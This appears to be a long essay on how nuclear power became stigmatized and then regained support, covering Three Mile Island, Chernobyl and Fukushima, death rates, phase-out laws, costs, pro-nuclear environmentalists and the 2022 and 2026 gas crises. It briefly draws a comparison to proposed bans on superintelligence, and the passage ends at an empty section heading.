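# The return of nuclear power in the 2020s and what reverses a technology's stigma

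## How nuclear power became a stigmatized technology

Nuclear power is electricity made from the heat of splitting atoms, mostly of uranium. Countries built reactors quickly in the 1960s and 1970s. After accidents in the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan, most of the richest democracies nearly stopped building them, and several decided to close the ones they had. In the 2020s, opinion turned in favor of nuclear power within a few years, even though the history of accidents was the same and new reactors had not become cheap. The Bertelsmann Foundation's *The Nuclear Option* cites polls in which nine in ten Germans backed their country's nuclear exit in 2011. In a 2025 survey, 55 percent of Germans wanted nuclear power back.

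The reversal is also relevant to AI, because some people want to prohibit building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in essentially all intellectual work. Broad aversion to nuclear power formed, was written into law and then receded.

### Stigma, norm and taboo

The ancient Greeks used the word "stigma" for a mark put on a person to signal disgrace. Kunreuther and Slovic (1999), in *Coping with Stigma*, describe how researchers extended it to technologies, places and products that people see as unduly dangerous. They acknowledge that some stigma is useful, such as the bad reputation of a restaurant with poor hygiene. The stigma of nuclear power, by contrast, makes people avoid a whole technology more than its measured risks would explain. Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* describes a study in which people supported more nuclear power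 when they saw only its risk numbers and did not know which technology they were for. Flynn, Peters and colleagues (1998), in *Risk, Media, and Stigma at Rocky Flats*, connect the aversion with losses in property values near nuclear facilities.

A norm is a shared standard of how actors should behave. After the Chernobyl accident, governments accepted that a country with a leaking reactor should warn its neighbors, and they wrote this duty into an international agreement. A taboo is a norm so strong that people hardly consider the forbidden act an option. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, applies the term to first use of nuclear weapons. Civil nuclear power was never taboo in that sense. Governments that turned against it debated it in parliament, held referendums on it and sometimes changed their policy more than once.

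Some of the aversion to nuclear power predates its famous accidents. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) asked groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, put nuclear power first, while experts put it much lower. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths, but the lay rankings did so only loosely. Lay people also considered how a hazard might kill, and they rated the risks of nuclear power as involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable, dreaded and potentially catastrophic, at or near the extreme on every undesirable trait in the survey. More than a quarter of respondents expected it to cause at least 100,000 deaths in a disastrous year. People judge such a hazard to be riskier than its average death toll suggests because they have no experience to weigh against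 the worst case they can imagine.

### The three accidents

On March 28, 1979, an equipment failure and operator mistakes caused reactor 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to lose coolant, and part of the core melted. Small amounts of radioactive gas and iodine escaped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US safety regulator, found no injuries or health effects. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, equate the commission's estimate of the average dose in the area with less than two days of natural background radiation, and its estimate of the highest dose outside the plant with roughly two mammograms. The state's governor advised pregnant women and small children living within five miles to leave, and about 140,000 people left. Kunreuther and Slovic use this kind of contained accident to argue that direct damage can be the smaller part of the cost.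 They estimate that if public reaction shuts down an industry, replacing its energy could cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

On April 26, 1986, operators at the Soviet nuclear plant at Chernobyl, in what is now Ukraine, were running a safety test on a reactor with critical design flaws when its power surged. Explosions tore the building open, and the burning core released radioactive material for about nine days. Soviet officials waited 36 hours before telling local residents. The authorities moved about 116,000 people out that year and more than 200,000 later. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) cites Finnish surveys in which favorable views of nuclear power fell from 35 to 22 percent right after the accident. *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) reports on a small sample surveyed just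 before the accident and a repeat of the survey just after. Dread had risen, but the perceived severity of the risk had fallen.

Estimates of Chernobyl's death toll vary with which deaths are counted. The UN's scientific committee on radiation counts only deaths it can tie to the accident: two workers in the explosion, 28 people from acute radiation sickness within months, and a small number since, chiefly from thyroid cancer in people exposed as children. In 2005 a group of UN agencies projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the roughly 600,000 people with the highest exposure. A year later researchers at the World Health Organization's cancer agency estimated about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, while Greenpeace, which campaigns against nuclear power, put the toll above 90,000. The larger numbers come from multiplying very small doses by very large populations, on the assumption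 that even the smallest dose carries a proportionate risk. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) gives tens of thousands of cancer cases over 80 years. Most of these, it notes, will be undetectable against the ordinary cancer rate, so the dispute cannot be settled by counting.

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami killed around 20,000 people in Japan and caused the accident at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant on the northeastern coast. Water as high as 14 meters overtopped the plant's 5.7-meter sea wall and flooded the backup generators in the basements. Without cooling, three reactor cores melted. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the epicenter but stood on higher ground behind a 14.7-meter wall, shut down safely. The chairman of Japan's independent investigation called the Fukushima accident "profoundly manmade". More than 150,000 people left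 their homes. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation, that of a plant worker with lung cancer. Officials in Fukushima Prefecture attribute about 2,300 more deaths to hardships after the disaster, above all the evacuation, which was especially deadly for the old and the sick.

### Deaths per unit of electricity

Every way of making electricity kills some people, so these tolls need to be compared with those of other energy sources. Our World in Data, a research publication based in Oxford, compiles a widely cited comparison of deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity. A terawatt-hour is about what 150,000 Europeans use in a year.

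| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The coal and gas figures come mostly from estimates of deaths from air pollution around European power plants, plus accidents in mining and transport. The wind and solar deaths are from accidents, such as falls during installation. The nuclear figure divides the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima, including those from evacuation, by all the electricity that reactors have produced, and it uses a Chernobyl count far below 4,000. Reactors have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so every additional 10,000 deaths adds 0.1 to the rate. Even with Greenpeace's projection, the nuclear figure would be about 1, which is much worse than wind or solar but a third of the figure for gas and a twenty-fifth of that for coal.

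The death rates understate the harm from coal and gas because they exclude climate damage, and they also leave out the dirtier coal burning in poorer countries. For nuclear power, they omit abandoned land, lost homes and years of anxiety. They also cannot include an accident worse than any so far, and two severe accidents provide little evidence for estimating the next. Still, the gap in death rates between nuclear power and coal is so wide that expected deaths cannot explain why governments closed reactors while coal plants kept running.

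### How fear became law

Ukraine, where the Chernobyl disaster happened, was among the first countries to restrict nuclear power by law. In 1990, after mass demonstrations in Kyiv, the parliament of Soviet Ukraine declared a five-year moratorium on new reactors, according to The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown*. Other governments went further and decided to close their reactors and build no more, a policy called a phase-out.

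- **Italy, 1987 and 2011.** Eighteen months after Chernobyl, voters rejected state support for nuclear plants in a referendum. The last reactor closed in 1990. A second referendum, three months after Fukushima, blocked a planned return.
- **Germany, 2002 and 2011.** A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens legislated a phase-out. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, suspended the extension three days after the Fukushima accident began, and within months set a final date of 2022. The last reactors closed in 2023.
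- **Belgium, 2003.** Parliament banned new reactors and limited existing ones to 40 years of operation. It scrapped the law in May 2025.
- **Switzerland, 2017.** In a referendum, 58 percent approved an energy law that bans new plants. Existing reactors may run for as long as the regulator considers them safe.
- **Taiwan, 2016 to 2025.** A newly elected government committed itself to closing all six operating reactors by 2025. The first closed in 2018 and the last in 2025.

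Only some of these decisions came soon after an accident. Belgium's came 17 years after Chernobyl, with Greens in the government, and Germany's first law came almost as late. Political parties kept nuclear power an issue between accidents. Germany's Greens have their roots in the anti-nuclear protests, and opposing nuclear power was close to a founding purpose for them. In Taiwan, the dispute was only partly about radiation. Lovering's *When Power Becomes a Liability* traces the opposition there to the island's democratization: an authoritarian government had built the plants without consulting local people, and opposing the plants was partly a way of opposing that government.

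### How much was stigma and how much was cost

Many countries that passed no such law stopped building reactors anyway, perhaps simply because they cost too much. The American record supports this explanation. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) reports that US utilities placed their last order in 1978, the year before the accident, and that every reactor they ordered after 1973 was cancelled. About 40 percent of all US cancellations came before the accident. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, growth in electricity demand had fallen from 7 percent a year to around 3, leaving utilities with far more capacity than they needed, and interest rates rose to about 20 percent. Builders had made things worse by starting some plants with as little as a tenth of the design complete.

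Nuclear plants have consistently cost more than planned. *The Nuclear Renaissance*, a critical review by an energy consultancy (Couture and van de Wiel, 2026), reports that 75 US plants begun between 1966 and 1977 cost 2.1 to 3.8 times their first estimates after inflation. Five Western projects begun since 2000 ran over budget by about 180 percent on average. Finland's Olkiluoto 3 took 18 years to build and France's Flamanville 3 took 17. Old reactors also struggled. The undamaged unit at Three Mile Island went back into service in 1985 and closed in 2019 with 15 years left on its license. Physics Today notes that cheap natural gas and slow growth in demand were hurting American plants in that period.

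Makarin and colleagues make the most ambitious case for the other side, that Chernobyl and the politics of fear stopped the building. They collected reactor counts for the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant and fitted a simple equation:

*yearly growth in operating reactors = β × (after Chernobyl) + country effect + controls + error*

Here β is the change in the number of reactors that an average country added each year. The estimate is −0.3, or between −0.6 and −0.7 after adjusting for national income or for each country's own trend. The drop was 0.7 to 1.2 reactors a year in the 15 democracies and 0 to 0.3 in the other 19 countries. Multiplying 0.301 by 34 countries and 38 years gives 389 missing reactors, almost all of them in democracies.

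They argue that fossil-fuel interests used the public's fear. Members of the US Congress who received more money from fossil-fuel firms voted against nuclear power more often, but only after 1986 and mainly in close votes. In Britain, Labour members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave many more anti-nuclear speeches after Chernobyl, but no more speeches about health or clean water. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such change.

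The political evidence is more convincing than the headline number. The equation compares the years before 1986 with the years after, so β also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the mid-1980s. Reactors can also take a decade or more from order to operation, and many did not open around 1990 because nobody had ordered them by 1980. An earlier version of the study, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, partly addresses this objection by tracing the slowdown to construction delays in democracies, but delays cannot explain the American plants that utilities had abandoned in the 1970s.

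Poberejsky and Gex blame Three Mile Island instead. They compare the United States with a weighted average of other countries and conclude that, without the accident, it might have 200 more reactors today. In response to the point about early cancellations, they note that utilities abandoned 32 reactors in mid-construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. But Makarin and colleagues, extrapolating the earlier trend, estimate the American shortfall after Chernobyl at 173 reactors. The two teams therefore attribute largely the same missing reactors to different accidents, and Koomey and Hultman would attribute many of them to neither. The accidents very probably slowed construction, but the totals are best read as illustrations.

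Fear and cost also reinforce each other. Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) lists the stricter licensing that followed the accidents as one of many causes of rising costs. Benson (2019), in *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*, compared plants around the world and found that the economics of nuclear, coal and hydroelectric plants depend on how decentralized a country's politics is. This fits the idea that local opposition raises builders' costs where local governments have the power to act on it. Yet costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island in those years. China has controlled its costs with stable rules and a coordinated industrial policy, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse* (2025), although the savings came mainly with the first few units of a design.

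Public opposition and high costs both held nuclear power back, and any account of its recovery has to distinguish them. A change in opinion can lift a ban or save an old plant from closure, but it does not by itself make a new reactor affordable.

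## The first revival and the environmentalists who changed sides, 2001 to 2021

The recovery of the 2020s followed an earlier one that began around 2001, when governments and utilities in North America and Europe started planning reactors again after two decades of building very few. Newspapers called it a "nuclear renaissance". In *Take a bow to the renewable revolution*, an essay from the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, Gunter (2026) mocks the industry for reusing the name and asks which renaissance people now mean. According to Couture and van de Wiel, web searches for "nuclear renaissance" reached a record high in 2026, after earlier cycles of enthusiasm that led to little.

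### What the renaissance planned and what it built

In May 2001 an energy task force under US Vice President Dick Cheney recommended expanding nuclear power. Gas prices were rising, existing reactors were running more reliably than in the 1980s, and climate change had given governments a new reason to support nuclear power. In 2005 Congress offered loan guarantees for up to 80 percent of a new plant's cost, a tax credit for electricity from the first plants, and insurance against regulatory delay. Between 2007 and 2009 utilities applied for licenses to build more than two dozen reactors.

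European governments also began to support new reactors. Finland's parliament approved one in 2002, France began building one in 2007, and the British government endorsed new plants in 2008. Sweden had voted for a phase-out in 1980, but in 2010 its parliament decided by 174 votes to 172 to let companies replace old reactors. In 2007 an executive of EDF, the French state utility, predicted that the British would be cooking their Christmas turkeys with power from a new nuclear plant by 2017. EDF now expects to open that plant, Hinkley Point C, in 2030.

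The American applications led to two finished reactors, units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. In South Carolina, utilities abandoned two more in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. The cost ratios below come from Couture and van de Wiel.

| Project | Opening date planned at the start | Opened | Cost compared with first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | 2009 | 2023 | about 3.7 times |
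| Flamanville 3, France | 2012 | 2024 | about 4 times |
| Vogtle 3 and 4, United States | 2016–17 | 2023–24 | about 2.5 times |
| Hinkley Point C, Britain | 2025 | expected 2030 | about 1.9 times so far |

The collapse in the United States began before the Fukushima accident, which often gets the blame. Nearly all the cost of a reactor comes before it sells any electricity, so investors have to guess what competing power will cost over the following decades. When American drillers learned to extract gas from shale, the average wholesale price of gas fell from almost $9 per million British thermal units in 2008 to about $4 in 2009. The utility Exelon gave low gas prices as its reason for dropping a planned nuclear plant in Texas in 2012. In 2010, Congress had also failed to pass a climate bill that would have put a price on carbon and made gas less attractive.

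The Fukushima accident directly ended some projects. The power company NRG had counted on money from Tokyo Electric Power, the owner of the wrecked Japanese plant, for two planned reactors in Texas, and it stopped investing in them in April 2011. The accident also ended the brief turns back toward nuclear power in Germany and Italy. Cost overruns then discredited the few Western projects already under way. China, the major exception, began building about ten reactors in 2010 alone, paused approvals after the accident and then resumed them.

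Public support also rose and then fell. The share of Americans in favor of nuclear power in Gallup's polls reached 62 percent in 2010 and dropped to 44 percent by 2016, with most of the fall coming after 2012 rather than in the months after the accident. So it took cheap energy as well as a disaster to reverse a recovery that had lasted about ten years. That reversal is a reason for caution about how firmly people hold the majority opinion of the 2020s.

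### The converts

While the renaissance rose and fell, a few environmentalists began to argue for nuclear power. In May 2004 James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed that living things help to regulate the Earth's climate, wrote in the *Independent* that nuclear power was the only green solution. He thought the world was warming too fast to wait for renewable energy, and that the dangers of radiation were minor by comparison. Lovelock had never opposed nuclear power, so he had not changed sides, and his article had no known effect on policy. But many readers regarded him as a founder of green thought, so his support made it harder to treat backing reactors as hostility to the environment.

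The industry saw the value of such allies. In 2006 the Nuclear Energy Institute, its American trade association, funded a coalition co-chaired by Patrick Moore, an early leader of Greenpeace.

Stewart Brand made a fuller case in *Whole Earth Discipline* (2009). Brand had edited the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a counterculture handbook, and had once shared the counterculture's suspicion of reactors. He now argued that they supply steady power from little land and leave a small volume of waste that people can store and monitor, while coal plants release theirs into the air. The book gave later converts most of their arguments. But when Brand debated the engineer Mark Jacobson, an advocate of wind and solar power, at a 2010 conference, audience support for nuclear power fell from about 75 to 65 percent.

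Mark Lynas, a British climate writer, had come to support nuclear power by 2008. George Monbiot, a *Guardian* columnist, did so because of Fukushima. Ten days after the tsunami he wrote that a monstrous earthquake and wave had hit an old plant with poor safety features, and that as far as anyone knew the radiation had not yet killed anybody. He feared that countries giving up reactors would burn more coal. In 2012 four former directors of Friends of the Earth wrote to the prime minister urging him to abandon new nuclear plants, while Monbiot, Lynas and two other writers wrote urging him to build them. The government continued with its plans for Hinkley Point C, which predated both letters.

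In November 2013 the climate scientists James Hansen, Ken Caldeira, Kerry Emanuel and Tom Wigley published an open letter to environmental groups. They wrote that wind and solar power could not grow fast enough to provide cheap and reliable energy at the scale required, and asked the groups to support safer reactor designs. Shellenberger (2014), in a slide presentation, quotes Hansen comparing faith in a rapid switch to renewables with belief in the Easter Bunny. About 300 groups signed a reply rejecting the request. The letter still put the groups in an awkward position, because they relied on these same scientists in their warnings about global warming.

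Robert Stone's documentary *Pandora's Promise*, also from 2013, shows Brand, Lynas and others explaining why they changed their minds. Stone had previously made a film about the harm from American nuclear weapons tests. The new film sold few cinema tickets, but CNN broadcast it nationally. It also features Michael Shellenberger, who co-founded the Breakthrough Institute, a California think tank, in 2007. The institute says it began arguing for nuclear power during the retreat that followed Fukushima.

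In 2015 the institute published *An Ecomodernist Manifesto*, written by Brand, Lynas, Stone and others. It argued that people should use land and energy more intensively and so leave more of the planet to other species. The manifesto favored nuclear fission because it produces a great deal of energy in a small space, and described it as the only zero-carbon technology already shown to be capable of meeting most of a modern economy's energy needs. The manifesto gave the movement a name and a philosophy, but it also lost the movement some sympathy. Monbiot agreed with it about reactors but attacked its views on farming and development.

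### The climate argument

These environmentalists started from the need to stop emissions from electricity while cars, heating and industry use more of it. Reactors generate power without combustion, but mining uranium, making fuel and pouring concrete cause emissions, so a fair comparison covers a plant's whole life. By that measure, nuclear power has no advantage over wind. In 2014 the UN's climate panel put the median for nuclear power at 12 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, compared with 11 for onshore wind, 48 for large solar farms, 490 for gas and 820 for coal.

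Wind and solar output depends on the weather, so a grid that relies on them needs storage, long transmission lines or backup plants, which have usually burned gas. Reactors run day and night. Advocates could point to the precedent of France, a large country that built most of its reactors in about 15 years and has had low-carbon electricity ever since.

The last step is to work out what replaces a reactor that closes or never opens. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Hausman found that gas plants replaced most of the electricity lost when the San Onofre plant in California stopped running in 2012, and that this added about 9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in a year.

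Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, applied this reasoning to the whole world. In outline, their calculation is:

*deaths avoided = nuclear electricity produced × deaths per unit from the fuels it replaced − deaths caused by nuclear power*

They estimated that from 1971 to 2009 nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths and 64 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions, roughly two years of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels at the time. Discover's *Nuclear Power Has Saved Millions of Lives, Report Says* (2013) puts the deaths caused by nuclear power at 4,900. The upper estimate of lives saved was above 7.5 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Life-saving case for nuclear*, and the biggest source of uncertainty was how deadly each fuel is.

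The estimate depends heavily on which fuel nuclear power is assumed to have replaced. Kharecha and Hansen assumed that coal would have supplied most of the electricity, which is reasonable for the 1970s and 1980s. Gas kills about a ninth as many people as coal per unit of electricity, so if gas had been used instead, the number of deaths avoided would have been closer to 200,000. For their projection to mid-century, Popular Science's *Over Time, Nuclear Power Would Kill Fewer People Than Petroleum* reports a range of 420,000 to 7 million deaths avoided, depending on which fuel nuclear power replaces. Nuclear power avoids very few deaths if it replaces wind and solar power, which are the alternatives opponents have in mind.

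### The environmentalist case against it

Most environmental opponents accept that reactors emit little carbon. Their best argument is that the same money would buy more wind or solar power. Couture and van de Wiel calculate that $10 billion buys 0.5 to 1.3 gigawatts of new nuclear capacity at recent Western costs, compared with about 7.5 gigawatts of solar or 5.8 to 10.2 of onshore wind. These figures overstate the advantage of wind and solar, because a reactor runs about 90 percent of the time. If solar farms average 20 percent of their capacity and wind farms 35 percent, $10 billion yields an average output of roughly 0.5 to 1.2 gigawatts from nuclear power, 1.5 from solar and 2 to 3.6 from wind. Wind and solar still produce more, but some of the money would have to go to storage and transmission, which would reduce their lead.

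Solar and onshore wind farms are also much faster to build, taking up to a year, while Couture and van de Wiel allow 125 to 213 months for a reactor. The delay matters because carbon dioxide accumulates, and a reactor that opens in 2040 does not reduce emissions in the 2030s. In The National Memo's *Nuclear Pitched As The New Green*, Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, expected nuclear power to make "at most" a minor contribution over the next few decades.

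Advocates often answer that small modular reactors, designs of up to about 300 megawatts meant largely for factory production, will be cheaper and quicker. The energy analyst Joseph Romm, in a set of slides, calls such an outcome unprecedented. Small reactors would have to overcome the high costs of large ones and the loss of economies of scale, and then keep getting cheaper for years.

Spent fuel is also a problem because it stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and the United States has nowhere to put it permanently, although Finland has built a deep repository. In a letter opposing a Senate bill, 119 organizations led by the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, or NIRS (2020), objected to the whole chain from uranium mines to demolished reactors. They wrote that most of these sites are in communities that are disproportionately rural, Indigenous, Black or poor. Someone who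 thinks it unjust to leave waste with people who never agreed to it has no reason to change their mind if reactors get cheaper or solar panels get more expensive.

Some groups have held to these views even though doing so hurt them politically. In NIRS's *Kerry-Lieberman Dirty Energy Bill Is No Solution to Climate Crisis* (2010), 200 organizations and small businesses pledged to oppose a US climate bill unless its sponsors made substantial changes, including removing all support for nuclear power. In 2021, 715 groups and businesses called nuclear energy dirty in a letter to Congress. InfluenceWatch lists representatives of Greenpeace, the Center for Biological Diversity and the Environmental Working Group among the signers. Friends of the Earth and the Sierra Club have also long opposed nuclear power.

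Other large groups no longer fit the old division. In 2018, the Nature Conservancy proposed raising nuclear power's share of the world's energy from about 8 to 33 percent. *Advanced Nuclear* (Kallgren and Higa, 2026), the National Wildlife Federation's review of new designs, takes no side. Although the Union of Concerned Scientists has criticized safety standards, in 2018 it supported financial help for existing reactors that were safe but losing money.

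Distinguishing existing reactors from new ones resolves much of the argument. The owners of a working plant have already paid for its construction, and closing it while gas plants still run nearly always raises emissions. For new plants, the evidence on cost and speed favors the critics, at least in the West. Charles Komanoff, an economist who once opposed nuclear power, disagrees. He calculated that 47 American reactors finished between the Three Mile Island accident and 2000 cost an average of $8,200 per kilowatt in today's money. Heatmap News' *Nuclear Is Cheaper Than We Think It Is* (2026) compares this with about $16,350 at Vogtle, and Komanoff expects costs to fall further. But even $8,200 is near the bottom of the range for recent Western projects, and no American builder has come close to it this century.

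### Diablo Canyon and the Finnish Greens

Pro-nuclear environmentalists therefore had their clearest successes at existing reactors. Diablo Canyon, on the Pacific coast, is California's last nuclear plant and produces about 9 percent of the state's electricity. Its site had already divided environmentalists in the 1960s, when the Sierra Club accepted it over the objections of its director, David Brower. After losing that fight and others, Brower left in 1969 and founded Friends of the Earth.

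In 2016 Pacific Gas and Electric agreed with unions and environmental groups to close its Diablo Canyon plant in California by 2025. Two employees, Heather Hoff and Kristin Zaitz, had founded Mothers for Nuclear on Earth Day that year to defend the plant. Both had grown up distrusting nuclear power, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The New Yorker profiles environmentalists in favor of nuclear* (2021). They argued that children would breathe dirtier air if the plant closed. In 2021 researchers at Stanford and MIT estimated that running it until 2035 would cut emissions from the state's power sector by more than a tenth and save $2.6 billion.

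During a heat wave in August 2020, California's grid operators cut off power to hundreds of thousands of homes. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who had opposed the plant, explained in a June 2022 article why she had changed her mind, as Thomas Thor's *Mothers for Nuclear Out to Save Clean Energy and the Planet Too* recounts. In September the legislature voted overwhelmingly to let the plant run until 2030 and to lend the owner up to $1.4 billion. The activists had made it respectable for Democrats to support the extension, but fear of blackouts probably decided the vote. The law left California's 1976 moratorium on new reactors in place.

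Finland's Greens changed their position as a party. They had left the government in 2002 over the approval of Olkiluoto 3 and in 2014 over a planned Russian-built reactor. A science and technology group within the party spent years making the climate case for nuclear power. In May 2022 the party conference adopted a program that described nuclear power as sustainable, supported longer lives for existing reactors and called for easier licensing of small ones. Russia had invaded Ukraine three months earlier, but the party's position had begun to soften well before that. The decision did not start any reactor, but it removed a reason for the party to leave government. Germany's Greens, which had a much longer history of anti-nuclear protest, did not follow.

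### *Glowing Reviews* and the question of money

*Glowing Reviews*, a Committee to Bridge the Gap study released on November 17, 2026, gives a less flattering account of this movement. Lead authors Haakon Williams and Alexander Dodd trace much of the growth in American support to a "pro-nuclear network" of donors, investors, advocates and companies. They date its campaign to a March 2014 meeting at a house in Portola Valley, in Silicon Valley. They use tax filings to count more than half a billion dollars in revenue for nine organizations between 2014 and 2024, and at least $54 million spent solely on promoting nuclear energy. They call the $54 million figure a substantial underestimate.

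Bill Gates, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen all have large holdings in nuclear companies and, according to the study, have all taken some part in efforts to win support for nuclear power. Some of this was public at the time. Fortune's *How startups can save nuclear tech* (2015) described an investment by Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, in the reactor company Transatomic Power. At the study's launch, Lyman blamed the campaign for weakening the US nuclear regulator, according to The Nuclear Skeptic's *Bombshell Report Exposes Web of Secret Architects* (2026).

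Williams and Dodd write that they take no stance on nuclear energy itself, but their organization, Committee to Bridge the Gap, does. *Nuclear Greenwashing*, its earlier page announcing the research, calls nuclear power a false solution to climate change and its promoters "propagandists". Staff began the investigation during the 2022 fight over Diablo Canyon, when they noticed that journalists were describing environmentalists as divided. This is a reason to be careful with the interpretation of the tax records, though it doesn't make the records wrong.

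Advocates had answered similar charges before. In Mothers for Nuclear's *Q&A*, Hoff and Zaitz deny that they are an industry front or are protecting their jobs, and say that nobody asked them to start the group. Yet Mothers for Nuclear's *Features and mentions* lists them as founding members of an advocacy council of the Nuclear Energy Institute. The Breakthrough Institute's *Funders*, an older page, states that the institute accepts money only from donors with no financial interest in its work. The page lists the venture capitalist Ray Rothrock as a donor. Nucleation Capital (2025), a fund that invests in nuclear companies, describes him as its adviser. The institute's current page still lists a Rothrock family fund but no longer includes the pledge. Other funding has no obvious link to the industry, such as the $250,000 for Breakthrough's reactor program listed in the Hewlett Foundation's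 *Breakthrough Institute* (2023).

Pro-nuclear funders also dispute which side has more money. In Inside Philanthropy's *Philanthropy's Critical Nuclear Moment* (2019), a vice president of Arnold Ventures, which supports Breakthrough, says that pro-nuclear groups receive far less than groups that want only renewables. In *Opposition to Nuclear Energy*, the Capital Research Center, a pro-nuclear think tank, puts the combined revenue of more than 300 opposing groups above $3.3 billion a year. That total has the same flaw as the half billion in *Glowing Reviews*, because it includes everything the groups spend on forests, fisheries and other causes. The $54 million figure, about $5 million a year, is more useful.

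The money is real and some advocates understated their ties to the industry, but the network cannot have started the movement. Lovelock, Brand, Monbiot and the four climate scientists made their arguments before anyone met in Portola Valley, and the Finnish Greens developed theirs within Finnish politics. Money may have mattered more in legislatures. The Climate and Development Lab's *Nuking Renewables?* (2026), by graduate students at Brown University, examined lobbying and testimony on nuclear bills in seven US states in 2025. Utilities, business associations, nuclear companies, conservative groups and labor unions took 261 positions in favor of 28 bills and seven against. Most of the opposition came from environmental groups.

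## The energy crises of 2022 and 2026

Two gas shortages changed opinion and policy on nuclear power much faster than the preceding two decades of climate arguments from environmentalists. Russia cut most of its pipeline gas deliveries to Europe around the time of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In March 2026 a war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage for about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas. Both shortages made energy security, meaning reliable access to affordable energy without depending on vulnerable imports, urgent for voters and ministers. Neither made new reactors cheaper or quicker to build, and the number of plants has so far changed much less than laws and opinions.

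### How a gas shortage makes a reactor more valuable

In Europe's wholesale markets, power plants offer electricity for each hour at roughly what it costs them to produce it. The market takes the cheapest offers first and works upward until supply meets demand. The last plant needed sets the price, and every plant that sells in that hour receives it. Wind, solar and nuclear plants cost little to run, so they come first. The last plant often burns gas, and its cost is roughly:

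*cost of gas-fired electricity = gas price ÷ efficiency + carbon permits + other running costs*

A modern gas plant turns about half of the energy in its fuel into electricity. When gas costs €20 per megawatt-hour, a common European price before 2021, the fuel for a megawatt-hour of electricity costs €40. When gas costs €100, that fuel costs €200, and in August 2022 gas briefly passed €300. A reactor's costs hardly change, because uranium accounts for little of them. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year. If gas plants set the electricity price in every hour, a rise from €40 to €200 would bring the reactor's owner almost €1.3 billion more a year.

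Actual windfalls were smaller because owners had sold much of their output in advance and, for seven months, the European Union capped the revenue of plants that did not burn gas. But a running reactor also reduces the gas a country has to import, and governments cared about that as much as about profits.

Reactors can also go offline during an energy crisis. At times in 2022, France's EDF had about half of its reactors shut down, partly because inspectors had found corrosion cracks in cooling pipes. French nuclear output fell to its lowest level in more than 30 years, and France, usually Europe's largest exporter of electricity, became a net importer. The shortfall pushed prices up across the continent just as Russian gas was running short.

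High gas prices are a strong reason to keep an old reactor open but a much weaker reason to order a new one. A plant ordered during a shortage opens ten or more years later and sells its electricity at a price that depends on the cost of gas at that time. Cheap gas helped end the American nuclear revival of the 2000s in this way.

### Opinion from 2021 to 2022

*A return to grace for nuclear power in European public opinion?* (Brugidou and Bouillet, 2023) compared support for nuclear power in six Western European countries before and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, using Obs'COP, a survey of attitudes to climate change in about 30 countries. Brugidou and Bouillet both work for the research division of EDF, which has an interest in the subject, but they also cite several other surveys in which support had been rising since 2019.

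| Country | Rise in support, in percentage points | Nuclear policy in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 18 | No reactors since 1990 |
| Germany | 15 | Closing its last three |
| United Kingdom | 14 | Building new ones |
| Spain | 13 | Closing all seven by 2035 |
| Belgium | 12 | Keeping two for ten more years |

Support rose less in France, where it was already high. The increases came from both the left and the right. People with no party affiliation, about a third of the sample, went from leaning against nuclear power to being roughly balanced.

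Brugidou and Bouillet explain the change using the political scientist John Kingdon's idea of a focusing event, a sudden event that draws public and political attention to one problem and opens a chance to change policy. Chernobyl and Fukushima had been focusing events that hurt nuclear power. The war in Ukraine drew attention to energy bills instead. Among the issues people named as most important in the survey, worries about risk had declined as the Covid-19 pandemic ebbed, while worries about the cost of living had climbed steeply. This shift reframed nuclear power as the answer to a different problem, since someone thinking about prices is more likely to see a reactor as a source of steady power than as a possible disaster.

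Old fears remained. In a separate 2022 survey, between 60 and 70 percent of people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom thought an underground store for nuclear waste would be dangerous for those living nearby. Even so, more people in these countries chose nuclear power than in 2021. If support grew because people were paying attention to something else, another accident could presumably bring their attention back to the dangers.

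Comparing two years cannot separate the war's effect from that of other events between them. Brugidou and Bouillet acknowledge that the rise in France clearly began before the invasion, and they trace it to election campaigns in which politicians on the right attacked wind farms. Support for coal also rose in 2022, which suggests that many people wanted any fuel that Russia could not cut off. The war probably accelerated a recovery that had already started.

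### What European governments changed

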